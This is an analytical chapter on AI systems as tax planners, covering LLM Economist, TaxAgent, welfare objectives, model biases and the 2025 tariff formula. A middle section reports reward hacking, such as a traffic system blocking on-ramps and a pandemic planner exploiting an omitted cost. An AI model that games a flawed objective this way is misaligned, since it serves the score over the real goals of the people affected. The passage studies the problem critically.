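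In October 2025, PolicyEngine (2025) ran a more informative trial, testing whether agents in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, could take over parts of policy research. One agent fetched data, another wrote the analysis scripts and a third produced the report. According to *AI Enters the Picture*, a chapter on PolicyEngine's work in the book *Society in Silico*, the agents matched human analysts on standard tasks, such as calculating poverty rates and the effect of a reform on each tenth of the population, but struggled when benefits interact. They would code Universal Credit and Housing Benefit correctly one at a time, but miss how the withdrawal of one affects the other.

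Such interactions can matter more than the income tax itself. The same chapter gives the example of an American family with a marginal rate of 67 per cent. Federal income tax accounts for only 22 points of that, state and payroll taxes add about 14, and the other 31 come from two tax credits that shrink as the family earns more. An agent that changed the income tax and overlooked the credits would badly misjudge what the family gains from working.

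PolicyEngine has since published a Claude Code plugin with 18 specialised agents for this kind of work. It deliberately limits what the AI decides. The legislature sets the policy parameters, any estimates of how people will respond come from published economic research, and people judge whether the reform is worth having. The AI is an operator, the lowest level of delegation, but it can still misread the request, in which case the software will correctly calculate the effects of the wrong reform.

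### A planner that works in text

Karten and colleagues give language models a much larger role. In the LLM Economist, a language model sets the tax rates, and language models also play the 100 workers. The program gives each worker a persona and draws their skill level from a distribution fitted to 2023 US census data. One worker is a 32-year-old entrepreneur who feels that high taxes punish success, and another is a 45-year-old teacher who thinks the wealthy should pay more. Workers choose their hours, as in Mirrlees's model, and the government shares out all the revenue equally.

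At the start of each tax year, the planner receives a text prompt that describes the spread of incomes and utilities, recent welfare scores, and the best tax schedules so far. It replies with a change to the rate in each bracket. The workers then have 128 steps to adjust their hours, after which the planner receives the resulting welfare score and tries again. The model's weights don't change during the run, so any information from earlier attempts has to be in the next prompt. A standard run lasts 3,000 steps, which gives the planner only about 23 attempts.

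The welfare score divides each worker's utility by their pre-tax income and adds up the results. A unit of utility therefore counts ten times as much for a worker who earns $20,000 as for one who earns $200,000.

Karten and colleagues varied the length of the tax year and measured how close the planner came to what they take to be the best achievable welfare:

| Steps per tax year | Total steps | Attempts (approx.) | Share of best welfare |
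|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 310 | 39 | 62.3% |
| 16 | 600 | 38 | 64.9% |
| 64 | 2,000 | 31 | 84.9% |
| 128 | 6,000 | 47 | 90.0% |
| 256 | 6,000 | 23 | 90.0% |

Short tax years fail, even though they give the planner plenty of attempts, because the workers need about 120 steps to settle after rates change. A planner that gets results sooner evaluates each schedule before the workers have finished adjusting to it. Two-level learning has the same problem when the planner starts too early.

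The team also tested the planner with parts of the prompt removed. When the prompt advised it both to try varied rates and to return to those that had worked, the planner reached 84.9 per cent of the best welfare. Without the advice to vary rates it reached 77.9 per cent, and without the advice to return to successful ones it reached only 63.0 per cent. The planner's success therefore seems to depend heavily on keeping a record of what worked, which needs no knowledge of economics. A short conventional program that varied the rates at random and kept the best result would have made a useful comparison, but the team doesn't report one.

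### Did it beat the Saez tax?

LLM Economist reports experiments in which the planner achieves lower welfare than Saez solutions, although it claims the opposite in its abstract.

In the main comparison, where the workers have personas and the schedule has the seven US brackets, the language model's schedule raised welfare by 93 per cent over the US federal schedule. The schedule labelled Saez raised it by 114 per cent, so welfare was about a tenth higher than under the language model's schedule. The Saez schedule also did better in a simpler setting, with three brackets and workers who care only about income and hours. Elsewhere in the paper, Karten and colleagues describe welfare under the language model's schedule as similar to welfare under the Saez baselines, which is a fairer summary.

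The Saez schedules had a large advantage, however, because the team built them from the language model's own solution. In the seven-bracket case, they couldn't estimate a single elasticity, so they replaced the Saez formula with a local search, trying variations on the planner's schedule and keeping whichever scored best. Such a search can hardly do worse than the planner, since it starts from the planner's schedule and keeps only improvements. In the three-bracket case, they used the formula, but with elasticities estimated around the planner's schedule.

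The comparison therefore can't show whether a language model designs better taxes than an economist who starts from scratch with the formula. The planner did not find the best schedule, since simple adjustments to its schedule added another tenth to welfare. I think the result supports using a language model to find promising schedules and an ordinary search to refine them.

Much of the 93 per cent gain over the US schedule may come from taxes that suit the simulated workers' opinions, with little change in what anyone earns or how long they work. In that setting, a language model judges whether each worker, given their persona, is satisfied with the taxes. Dissatisfied workers lose utility, and the team set the penalty so that getting one bracket wrong halves a worker's utility. For one worker they follow through a run, the penalty starts large and has almost gone by the end.

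### TaxAgent

*TaxAgent* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to set seven tax rates in a simulated economy of 50 households over 120 months. Language models also play the households, deciding each month how much to work and what share of their money to spend. Prices and wages rise when demand exceeds supply. The model that sets the taxes is given every household's income and wealth, its own past rates, and recent figures for equality and productivity. In the example printed in the paper, it had moved from the US rates to rounder and mostly higher ones, raising the top rate from 37 to 45 per cent.

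The team scored each tax system by equality multiplied by productivity, much as Zheng and colleagues did. For the first 40 months TaxAgent scored no higher than the US schedule or the Saez tax. After that it scored consistently higher than both. Unemployment was between 2 and 5 per cent under all three, compared with more than 10 per cent with no taxes. Inflation under TaxAgent settled at about 8 per cent, higher than under the Saez tax. Wang and colleagues call this healthy, but most central banks aim for around 2 per cent.

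Inflation may have raised TaxAgent's score. "Productivity" here means the households' average wealth, and the definition doesn't adjust for inflation. At 8 per cent a year, prices more than double in ten years. If the wealth figures are in current dollars, a tax system under which prices rise faster can score higher on productivity even if households can't buy more.

The Saez baseline also looks wrong. For the full schedule, Wang and colleagues print a formula that gives a higher tax rate when people respond more strongly to taxes, which is the opposite of Saez's result. It also gives rates near 100 per cent on the lowest incomes and near zero on the highest. The team criticises the Saez tax for being regressive, but if they ran the formula as printed, that criticism applies to their version of the tax rather than to Saez's.

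The lead also does not hold for every model. When Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other language models, the score with GPT-4o fell after month 100 to roughly the level of the other tax systems. They still concluded that the choice of model makes little difference.

TaxAgent still relies on the "contentious welfare calculations" that its paper says it avoids. The prompt shows the planner equality and productivity every time, and the team ranks the results by equality multiplied by productivity, which is a social welfare function. The prompt leaves the balance between the two open, asking only for the society that the planner considers best. But a planner can't choose between a richer society and a more equal one without some view of how much each is worth. In the Saez formula that view is the number g, which anyone can read and dispute, while in TaxAgent it depends on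 what the language model absorbed in training and could change when the supplier updates the model.

### What newer models change

Both planners used models that were small for their time and are now old. The LLM Economist used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and TaxAgent used Qwen Turbo. A better model would probably search better. When Karten and colleagues replaced Llama throughout their simulation, welfare rose from 90.0 per cent of the best level to 97.8 per cent with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 98.2 per cent with GPT-4o. This leaves little room for a 2026 model to improve on that task, and a stronger planner would still be designing taxes for the same 100 simulated workers.

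A study with no tax planner in it shows how much depends on those simulated people. Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, placed 100 language-model agents in a simulated version of Lakeside, a tourist district of Pokhara in Nepal. The agents work shifts, run businesses, set prices and buy food, and the program accounts for every rupee. Business revenue was 4.62 times as high with the most tourists tested as with the fewest. About 50% more businesses made sales, and each took in roughly three times as much.

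Almost none of the money circulated further. Wages rose by a statistically insignificant 3 per cent, and owners changed the prices of only 0.3 per cent of the items on sale. When the researchers gave 20 randomly chosen agents 5,000 rupees each, the agents still held 96.7 per cent of that money at the end of the two-week run, whereas people typically spend 20 to 50 per cent of a windfall.

A planner that learned from this town would reach some strange conclusions. Both TaxAgent and the LLM Economist share out tax revenue as equal payments, which here would sit in people's accounts and do almost nothing for local trade. A tax on business takings would seem to cost workers nothing, because takings have no visible connection to wages. A planner can't discover from inside the simulation that its taxpayers behave oddly, and whether language models can stand in for real households at all is a larger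 question.

When Regmi and colleagues replaced the model playing the agents, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8, with OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss-20b, every outcome they measured changed. Deleting the agents' memories had no detectable effect. So a tax that looks best with one company's model playing the taxpayers might not look best with another's. The results also depend on how long the simulation runs. After two weeks, the ranking of agents by wealth had barely changed (a correlation of 0.96 with the starting order), but in a single run of 26 weeks the correlation fell to 0.75. A planner who judged a tax on two weeks of data would miss most of that movement.

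Another approach is to learn households' behaviour from data. In *Economic World Model*, Mi, Ming and colleagues (2026) trained simulated households on American spending surveys and fitted the rest of the economy to national statistics. A language model, DeepSeek Flash, proposed tax policies and tested them in this simulated economy before choosing one. Simulated GDP for 2025 was 8.89 per cent higher than when DeepSeek Flash chose without testing, and 10.29 per cent higher when the simulation included an epidemic.

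Trying policies out first clearly helps, but these percentages are hard to take at face value. A tax reform that added 9 per cent to American output in one year would be extraordinary. The gain may mainly reflect how poor the direct choices were, or how sharply this simulated economy reacts to taxes. The experiment also rewards GDP alone, and in TaxAI a government that pursued GDP left most households worse off.

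### Can the stated reasons be relied on?

Language models have two practical advantages over reinforcement learning. Officials can change the instructions in ordinary words, for instance by asking the planner to leave the lowest bracket alone, while a reinforcement learning team would usually have to alter the program and train again. A language model can also offer an intuitive explanation for any schedule, which Zheng and colleagues lacked when their winning schedule taxed middle incomes most heavily.

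In *Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting*, Dubey, Gupta and Agarwal (2026) note that a policy answer can be fluent and well argued and still imply an unstable economy. They propose training a small language model inside six standard macroeconomic models. At each turn, the language model picks a policy lever and how much to change it, and may add a short rationale. The reward depends on what happens to variables such as inflation and output, with penalties for invalid or large actions. The rationale doesn't affect the reward, so this training could produce better policies without making the explanations more accurate.

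The economics in a planner's explanation may be wrong, or it may be right but have nothing to do with why the model chose the rate. Outsiders can check the economics by running the simulation. If the explanation for a lower top rate is that high earners will work more, they can count those earners' hours. To check whether the stated reason affected the choice, researchers have to change that reason in the prompt. If the explanation for a higher top rate is rising inequality, they can give the model the same prompt with falling inequality and see whether the rate comes down. Neither Karten and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues report a test like this.

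TaxAgent's prompt asks for seven numbers and tells the model not to show its reasoning, so there are no stated reasons to test. The LLM Economist records its reasoning, which Karten and colleagues count as an advantage over reinforcement learning. In the version where workers vote for their planner, each candidate publishes its reasoning along with its tax schedule. One candidate predicts that "founders will back me" if it promises lower middle rates and a larger research rebate, and that teachers won't oppose a small rise at the very top. These predictions are about votes and don't show whether the schedule would raise welfare.

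## What has to be set up correctly before the AI starts?

Before a planner can search for good taxes, people have to supply an objective for scoring outcomes, a list of the taxes it may change, constraints, and parameters that describe how the economy works. The search takes all four as given. If one is wrong, the planner still produces a precise tax schedule, which may look normal because it may well be the best answer to the problem as stated.

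### Two people and two policies

Suppose an economy contains two people. Policy A gives them incomes of 100 and 20, and policy B gives them 60 and 30. Three common objectives score the policies like this:

| Objective | Policy A | Policy B | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total income | 120 | 90 | A |
| Sum of the logarithms of income | 7.60 | 7.50 | A |
| Equality × productivity | 40 | 60 | B |

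Total income does not depend on who gets the money. A logarithmic scale measures proportional changes, so doubling a poor person's income counts as much as doubling a rich person's. Moving from A to B raises the lower income by 50 per cent and cuts the higher one by 40 per cent, and on this scale the cut is slightly larger than the rise.

The AI Economist, by Zheng and colleagues, uses equality times productivity as one of its two objectives. With two people, the formula simplifies to total income minus the gap between the incomes, which equals twice the lower income. It therefore ranks policies only by the poorer person's income. Incomes of 100 and 20 get the same score as incomes of 20 and 20, though total income is three times as high in the first case.

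With more people, the same formula equals a weighted sum of incomes, in which the weight falls in equal steps from 2 for the poorest person to 0 for the richest. Few officials would guess from the name "equality times productivity" that the richest person's income gets no weight. In the Saez formula, this corresponds to setting g, the weight on top earners' losses, to zero for that person.

No computation can settle which policy is right. The example already gives the exact outcome of each policy, so better data or a more realistic simulation would not help. The choice depends on whether you think the extra 40 that one person gets under A is worth the 10 that the other loses.

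The choice of policy can also depend on a parameter that looks technical. Economists often use a family of welfare functions in which a parameter, η, controls how quickly extra income loses value. Setting η to 0 gives total income, and setting it to 1 gives the sum of the logarithms of incomes. In this example, the better policy switches from A to B when η passes about 1.2. A team that used 1 would therefore recommend A and a team that used 1.5 would recommend B, even though both had solved their own problems correctly.

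A small test can make the choice of objective look less important than it is. Zheng and colleagues got similar tax schedules from their two objectives with four workers, but different schedules with ten. In the ten-worker case, rates were lower overall when the planner maximised equality times productivity.

### What the objective leaves out

Equality times productivity doesn't count effort. Policy B would get the same score whether both people worked 35 or 70 hours a week to earn their 60 and 30. This kind of omission hurt households in TaxAI, where a government that maximised GDP got most of them to work more and consume less.

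*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) defines an objective as misspecified if the policy that scores best on it serves people's real goals less well than the best available policy would. "Reward hacking" is the informal name for what happens when a system optimises a flawed objective. In the paper's traffic example, the objective is the average speed of cars, and the system may block the on-ramps to the motorway so that the cars already on it move quickly.

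The best-documented case in public policy comes from a pandemic simulator. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) describes it as a model of how an infection like COVID-19 spreads, in which a planner uses test results to set how strict the lockdown is. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) gave the planner an objective that covered public health and the economy but left out politics. A larger neural network did better on both health and the economy than a smaller one by imposing restrictions much sooner.

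A government can lose support by imposing restrictions early, because it has to close shops while few people are ill, and the objective left out this loss. The larger network was better at finding the strategy that scored well because of this omission, so a more capable planner would not have fixed the problem. Similarly, if the objective for a tax policy leaves out the burden of complicated forms, or of forcing families to move house, a better search will find more tax schedules that impose those burdens.

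Stability is easy to leave out too. The AI Economist can reset all seven tax rates every year, and neither of its objectives directly penalizes it for doing so, but real households take out mortgages and choose careers on the assumption that taxes will stay fairly stable. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026) includes a simulated regulator trained by reinforcement learning, whose reward did not fully count institutional stability. The paper presents the result as a warning about the design of objectives, but adds that the regulator may have had too little training, so this is weaker evidence than the pandemic case.

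Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues propose a way to repair an objective that people have already written. They train a planner on the original objective, then ask people to compare its results with those of a trusted reference policy. The method uses these comparisons to learn a correction, mainly by lowering the score of behaviour that the original objective overrated. The cycle then repeats. For taxes, the current schedule would be a natural reference policy, and officials would compare a simulated decade under each policy instead of debating the formula for the objective.

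This method needed far fewer comparisons than learning an objective from scratch. But in the experiments, a program generated the preferences from a single true objective that the researchers knew. Voters don't share a single objective. A pensioner and a young parent might disagree about which of two simulated decades is better, and the method would still need a rule for combining their answers.

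### When nobody states an objective

A planner with no stated objective, like TaxAgent's, defaults to the leanings of its language model. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 have tried to measure these leanings.

Models lean left on political questionnaires. *The Hidden Bias* (2025) used the Political Compass, which scores answers on an economic and a social axis, and every model it tested came out economically left and socially libertarian. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) had models answer as 200,000 different personas, and most of the answers stayed in the same quadrant. Personas did move some answers a long way, and those from the largest version of Llama 3.1 in the study covered about half of the political map. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) reviews earlier work and reports that the left lean remains after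 controlling for prompt wording, though models also take right-leaning positions on some topics.

From this, one might expect a language model to choose heavy redistribution. Experiments in which models actually hand things out point in a different direction. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, asked 20 models to share out tasks among 12 recipients of differing ability. Receiving a task counted as a benefit, like getting a job. Giving the tasks to the ablest recipients produced more for the group, and spreading them around was fairer. Fairness here is 1 minus the Gini index of the tasks, and efficiency is successful tasks divided by cost:

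| Who chose the recipients | Fairness | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| The 20 language models (range) | 0.42–0.64 | 35–69 |
| Random choice | 0.82 | 34 |
| Rule favouring the best performers | 0.25 | 122 |
| Rule favouring whoever had the fewest tasks | 0.96 | 39 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the models put productivity ahead of equality. The models produced more than random choice did, but they gave up a lot of fairness for gains well below those of the rule favouring the best performers. Random choice beat 15 of the 20 models on the study's combined score, which multiplies fairness by efficiency. One reason is that several models gave more weight to the initial ability ratings than to the recipients' actual results. The pattern therefore partly reflects poor allocation, as well as a preference for output.

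The prompt's wording changed the results considerably. Promising rewards for equal distributions, or threatening penalties for unequal ones, raised fairness by 0.08 on average. Presenting fairness as a value in its own right raised it by only 0.02. When the team limited DeepSeek-V3 to one-sentence answers, its fairness fell from 0.59 to 0.45. An official who asks for a short answer to save time could unintentionally get a less equal policy.

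The result can also depend on whether the model proposes a policy or picks one from a list. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) tested older models on problems in which a few people value the same goods differently. Human subjects often chose the division that left everyone about equally satisfied. The models rarely proposed such a division, and maximised total welfare unless the prompt asked for fairness. But when GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were asked to pick the fairest option from a menu, they consistently chose the one that left everyone about equally satisfied. A finance ministry could therefore get one answer by asking for a fair tax schedule and another by asking which of five schedules is fairest.

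Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 the social budgets of Spain and Germany to divide among twelve areas, without telling them what the budgets should achieve. On average, the models put about 15 per cent into pensions and older people, compared with 40 to 45 per cent in actual European social spending. For Spain, the share ranged from 7.9 per cent with GPT-4o to 25.6 per cent with Claude. The models gave housing about four times its actual share. Only Claude's budgets differed substantially between the two countries.

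Some of this gap comes from the set-up. The twelve areas included education, justice and the environment, which barely feature in the reference budget, so funding them meant taking money from other areas. The prompts also mentioned housing shortages in both countries, which probably pushed up spending on housing. But the set-up can't explain the difference between 7.9 and 25.6 per cent, because all four models got the same prompt. If a government doesn't state its objective, how much pensioners get will depend partly on which supplier's model it uses.

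A model's ideological leanings can also affect its predictions about cause and effect, where they are harder to spot. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 20 models predicted the direction of effects that economists had measured in published studies. It focused on questions where supporters of government intervention and supporters of free markets would expect different answers, such as whether a higher minimum wage reduces hiring. Seventeen of the models were more accurate when the published result fitted the interventionist view. The average gap in accuracy was 8.5 percentage points for closed models and 14.2 for open ones, and it persisted across five wordings of the prompt.

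The interventionist answer was correct in 58 per cent of these cases, so a model that favoured the more common answer when unsure would also show a gap. The gap was slightly reversed in the newest models in the study, including Claude Opus 4.6, which was 3.3 points more accurate when the result fitted the free-market view. The average gap favoured the interventionist view in all seven fields studied, including taxation, though by only 1 point in trade.

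For a tax planner, an error of this kind may be worse than a political preference. An official can disagree with a model's stated preference for equality, but will probably take a claim that a tax rise won't reduce employment as a summary of the evidence.

None of these studies asked a model to set tax rates, and companies have since replaced the models tested. The results also conflict, since the questionnaires suggest that models support redistribution, while the allocation experiments suggest that they tolerate inequality. A government can't predict an AI planner's tax choices from the planner's score on a political questionnaire. The government would do better to state the objective as a formula, then vary the wording around it and check that the planner's rates stay the same.

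### Which taxes may the AI change?

A planner can only find the best policy among those it can choose. Zheng and colleagues call their results approximately optimal for the set of policies they allowed. Their planner couldn't move a bracket threshold, tax land or pay more to the poor than to the rich.

Requiring the AI planner to share tax revenue equally has a large effect on the tax rates it recommends. Suppose a town of 100 people wants to give its ten poorest residents $1,000 each. If everybody must receive the same payment, the town has to collect $100,000. If it can pay only those ten, it needs $10,000, although payments that shrink as people earn more also discourage earning. A planner limited to equal payments will therefore tend to recommend higher tax rates. A reader might conclude that helping the poor requires high rates, when the equal-payment rule is much of the reason the rates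 are high.

Leaving benefits off the list of what the AI can change can be just as misleading. The American family with a marginal rate of 67 per cent would still lose 45 cents of each extra dollar it earned if federal income tax were abolished. An AI allowed to change only income tax might correctly report that cutting it does little for such families, but never mention the tax credits that shrink as they earn more.

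The list can also be too long. The AI Economist has to apply the same tax schedule to everyone. Without that rule, a planner could raise its score by setting a personal rate for each worker, high for those who would keep working anyway and low for those who would otherwise stop. That would come close to the tax on ability that Mirrlees thought ideal but impossible, and most people would see it as a penalty for being conscientious.

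### Constraints

A constraint can rule out the policy that scores best on the objective. If the law guarantees everyone an income of at least 25, policy A is illegal and B is chosen under all three objectives. If someone enters the minimum as 15 by mistake, A is allowed again, and a planner that maximises total income will choose it.

How the team writes the constraint matters as much as the number. A program can exclude every policy that breaks the limit, or it can subtract a penalty from the score, which often makes training easier. Suppose the penalty is 2 points for every unit by which an income falls short of 25. Policy A then loses 10 points, but its score of 110 still beats B's 90, so the planner chooses A even though it leaves an income below the guaranteed minimum. B would win only if the penalty were above 6 points per unit.

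Revenue is another constraint that a simulation can omit without anyone noticing. The AI Economist returns all the tax it collects to the workers, so it never has to pay for hospitals or roads, and a tax schedule that raised nothing would be acceptable. A real government would need to add a revenue target, and whether a schedule meets it depends on how people respond. In the earlier example, raising the top rate from 50 to 51 per cent brought in about $5,000 per top earner with an elasticity of 0.25, but would bring in only about $2,000 with an elasticity of 0.5. If the simulation assumed 0.25 and the true figure was 0.5, the schedule would meet the target in the simulation, but the treasury would receive 60 per cent less from the change than it expected.

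### One wrong parameter: the 2025 tariff formula

A real case shows how far a single parameter can move a tax. On 2 April 2025, President Trump announced tariffs, which are taxes on imports, on nearly every trading partner of the United States. The president called them reciprocal and described them as half of what each country's own trade barriers amounted to. The administration had not measured those barriers one by one, which it considered close to impossible. As a stand-in, it calculated the tariff that would bring trade with each country into balance:

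tariff = (m − x) / (ε × φ × m)

Here m is what the United States imports from the country and x is what it exports there, so m − x is the trade deficit. The elasticity ε is the percentage by which imports fall when import prices rise by 1 per cent. The pass-through φ is how much import prices rise for each percentage point of tariff. A tariff of t raises prices by φ × t, which cuts imports by ε × φ × t × m. Setting that cut equal to the deficit and solving for t gives the formula. The administration then halved the result and charged at least 10 per cent.

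It set ε to 4 and φ to 0.25. These multiply to 1, so the formula reduces to the deficit divided by imports. In an example from AEI's *President Trump's Tariff Formula Makes No Economic Sense* (2025), the United States imports $100 million from a country and exports $50 million to it. The formula gives 50 per cent, and the tariff is half that, 25 per cent. Vietnam's tariff came out at 46 per cent.

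Kevin Corinth and Stan Veuger, economists at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank, found an error in φ. The value of 0.25 describes how tariffs affect retail prices, but ε measures the response to import prices, the prices importers pay at the border. The study the government cited gives 0.945 for import prices. Using that figure cuts every calculated tariff to about a quarter of its size. Vietnam's falls from 46 to 12.2 per cent, and Lesotho's, the highest, from 50 to 13.2. Of the 57 trading partners AEI lists, 45 would face the 10 per cent minimum.

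AEI's *Trump's Tariff Formula Is Still Wrong* (2025) reports that an unnamed White House official defended the government's value for φ by arguing that people choose between a BMW and a Chevy by the retail price, so retail prices are the right measure. The official added that an elasticity of 2 might be more reasonable than 4, and that it would have doubled the tariffs. AEI replied that the government's own document defines φ in terms of import prices. Brent Neiman, an author of the cited study, agreed that a value near 0.95 was correct. Axios' *Trump tariffs based on massive error, conservative think tank says* reports that Neiman's co-author Alberto Cavallo said it was unclear whether the government had used their findings properly.

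The official is right that shoppers look at retail prices, but anyone who measures φ with retail prices has to measure ε with them too. With import prices, ε × φ is 4 × 0.945, so one point of tariff cuts imports by about 3.8 per cent. If retail prices rise by only 0.25 per cent for each point, ε must be about 15 to produce the same fall. Multiplying 4 by 0.25 combines ε for import prices with φ for retail prices, which makes imports seem much less responsive to tariffs than they are under either measure used consistently.

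The official's point about ε has more force, because the tariff is just as sensitive to that number. These are the rates the formula would give for Vietnam:

| | φ = 0.25 | φ = 0.945 |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 4 | 46% | 12% |
| ε = 2 | 92% | 24% |

The tariffs have since provided new evidence on φ. Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal (2026), in *Tariffs in 2025*, compared imports whose tariffs rose a lot with imports whose tariffs rose less. Their main estimate is that 90 per cent of the tariff passed through to the prices importers paid, and their estimates range from 80 to 100 per cent depending on the method and the period. That puts φ between 0.8 and 1, far above 0.25. With ε at 4, Vietnam's rate would be between 11.5 and 14.4 per cent.

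Even with φ corrected, the formula's derivation would still assume that a tariff on one country doesn't change imports from any other. But China's share of American imports fell from 23 to 7 per cent between December 2017 and December 2025, while the share from the rest of East Asia rose from about 18.5 to 34.1 per cent. Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal attribute much of the shift away from China to tariffs, and say it is uncertain whether the 2025 tariffs will reduce the overall trade deficit.

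The choice of data also affected the tariff rates. The National Taxpayers Union pointed out that the calculation used a single year of data, and that several countries' rates would change considerably with a five-year average. The calculation also counted goods that the tariffs exempt. Iraq got a high rate because it sells the United States a lot of oil, but the oil is exempt, so the rate falls on Iraq's other exports.

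The objective also has to be set correctly. The Tax Foundation noted that the tariff formula is not particularly useful unless you believe trade with each country should balance. A country can run a deficit with its coffee supplier and a surplus with its aircraft customers without anyone cheating. LAist was more sympathetic, since tariffs raise prices and higher prices reduce imports. But it called the calculation very rough because the formula treats bananas, oil and computers alike.

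No senior official took responsibility for the formula. The White House first credited it to the Council of Economic Advisers, but the council's chairman, Stephen Miran, then said someone else in the administration had suggested it. The Supreme Court struck down the tariffs in February 2026 because the president lacked the legal authority to impose them, not because of the arithmetic.

Soon after the announcement, people on social media noticed that chatbots could produce much the same formula. *Trump's tariff formula has fancy Greek symbols. No one is sure why* (Roberts, 2025) reports that The Verge asked several chatbots for an easy way to set tariffs that would fix trade deficits, and got largely similar answers. Roberts says the "best guess so far" is that the White House used AI as a shortcut.

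The chatbots' answers do not show that the White House used AI. Dividing the deficit by imports is about the simplest way to turn one into a percentage, so a person could easily arrive at it without AI. The people testing the chatbots had also seen the formula already and could have worded their questions to lead to it.

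## How closely must the simulated economy match the real one?

Suppose a government has sent out several one-off tax rebates, and its economists find that households spent 20 cents of each dollar. The government now plans a permanent tax cut and uses the same figure to forecast spending. The forecast could easily be too low, because a family that expects the money every year can afford to spend more of it than a family that expects it once. The economists measured the 20 cents correctly, but they measured it under occasional rebates, and a permanent cut changes how people behave.

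Relationships measured under one policy can change under another, so past data may mislead anyone planning a new policy. Economists call this the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who set it out in 1976. The usual remedy is to model what people want and what they are able to do, which should change less than their behaviour, and use that to predict how they would behave under the new policy.

Zheng and colleagues write that the AI Economist "does not suffer from the Lucas critique", because its workers and planner adapt to each other. Nobody has to assume that the workers will behave as before under a new tax schedule, which is an advantage over extrapolating from old data. But the workers' responses depend on the aims and options that the team gave them, and if those are wrong, the workers will adapt to a problem that real workers don't face.

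A simple model shows how much the aims matter. A worker with hourly wage w keeps a share k of each dollar earned, and chooses hours h to make this score as high as possible:

k × w × h − hⁿ / n

Each simulated worker weighs take-home pay against the burden of work. The programmer sets a number, n, and the larger it is, the faster that burden grows with long hours. When workers choose their best hours, the elasticity of their income is exactly 1 / (n − 1). If n is 5, the elasticity is 0.25, and the Saez formula (with a at 1.5) gives 73 per cent as the top rate that raises the most revenue. If n is 3, the elasticity is 0.5 and the rate is 57 per cent. The workers adapt perfectly to every tax schedule in both cases, so the programmer can't choose between 3 and 5 without evidence of how real people responded to past taxes. Adaptive workers had seemed to make that evidence unnecessary.

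The options open to workers also matter, and workers in Gather-Trade-Build can't retire, emigrate, study for a better job or hide income. Zheng and colleagues also assume that workers are rational, and argue that this suits taxation because the stakes are high and people face the same decision repeatedly. This assumption is more plausible for a business owner with an accountant than for someone deciding whether an extra shift will cost them a benefit. They acknowledge that their economy lacks the full range of choices and costs that real people face, and say their conclusions are "not meant to be applied in the real world".

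Karten and colleagues claim, more modestly, that the LLM Economist mitigates the Lucas critique by having the simulated workers vote for their planner, because the rules then evolve with the economy. It is hard to see why voting would help, since the critique is about how people respond when rules change, and voting changes the rules without making the simulated responses any more accurate. Using a language model to play the workers may even bring the problem back, since the model learned about taxpayers from text written under existing taxes.

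### Why matching today's incomes is not enough

Both versions of the simple model can reproduce people's current incomes perfectly, so comparing simulated incomes with current ones can't show which version is right. If a worker earns $100,000 and pays a flat 40 per cent tax, the programmer can adjust the hourly wage until the simulated income is exactly $100,000, whether n is 3 or 5. But if the tax rate then rises to 50 per cent, income falls to about $95,500 in one version and $91,300 in the other, so the tax rise brings in an extra $7,800 or $5,600.

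A tax designer needs to know the treatment effect, which is the change in behaviour that a policy causes. Researchers who use language models as stand-ins for people often check only whether the models match the level of behaviour. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) describe a common approach called "validate-then-simulate", in which researchers show that a model's answers resemble human answers in one setting and then treat the two as interchangeable in a related one. For taxes, this would mean checking that simulated households report realistic incomes and spending, and then assuming that real households would respond to a new tax as the simulated ones do.

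Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested whether this step is safe. They used an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries either received one of 11 climate messages or exercises, such as writing a letter to future generations, or received none. The experiment measured people's beliefs about climate change, their support for climate policies, and how many trees they earned by doing a work task. Li and Ji gave three language models each participant's profile, including age, education, possessions and politics, and asked the models to answer as that person. They compared the results with two ordinary regressions:

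| Average error, on a scale of 0 to 100 | Language models | Regressions |
|---|---|---|
| Individual answers | 24.3 to 26.1 | 23.0 to 23.7 |
| Treatment effects | 8.7 to 9.4 | 4.3 to 4.4 |

The language models' average error was 1.07 times that of the regressions on individual answers, but 2.10 times on treatment effects. These ratios can differ because people's answers vary far more from person to person than a message changes any one person's answer. A model can misjudge a message's effect by 9 points while barely increasing an average error of 25 points per person.

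Making the simulated answers more realistic often made the estimated effects less accurate. Li and Ji chose their prompts using only people who had received no message, much as a government would have to choose before a reform. For all three models, the prompt with the lowest error on individual answers was one that included real answers from six similar people. But it increased the error on treatment effects in eight of nine cases. For Claude's estimates of tree planting, the error rose from 8.4 points to 44.2. Another prompt, which made the models reason through a psychological theory first, reduced the error on effects in eight of nine cases. A team selecting for realism would not reliably have picked it.

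One reason is that beliefs and actions were much more closely linked in the simulated data than in the human data. Among the human participants, the correlation between climate beliefs and tree planting was only 0.11. In GPT's simulated data, it was 0.39 with the basic prompt and 0.75 with the theory-based one. When Li and Ji rewrote messages to argue the opposite, simulated beliefs generally moved in the expected direction, but simulated actions followed no consistent pattern. A tax simulation could go wrong in the same way if it is built on the assumption that people who call a tax unfair will work less because of it. This is a real risk in the LLM Economist, whose workers have strong opinions about taxes.

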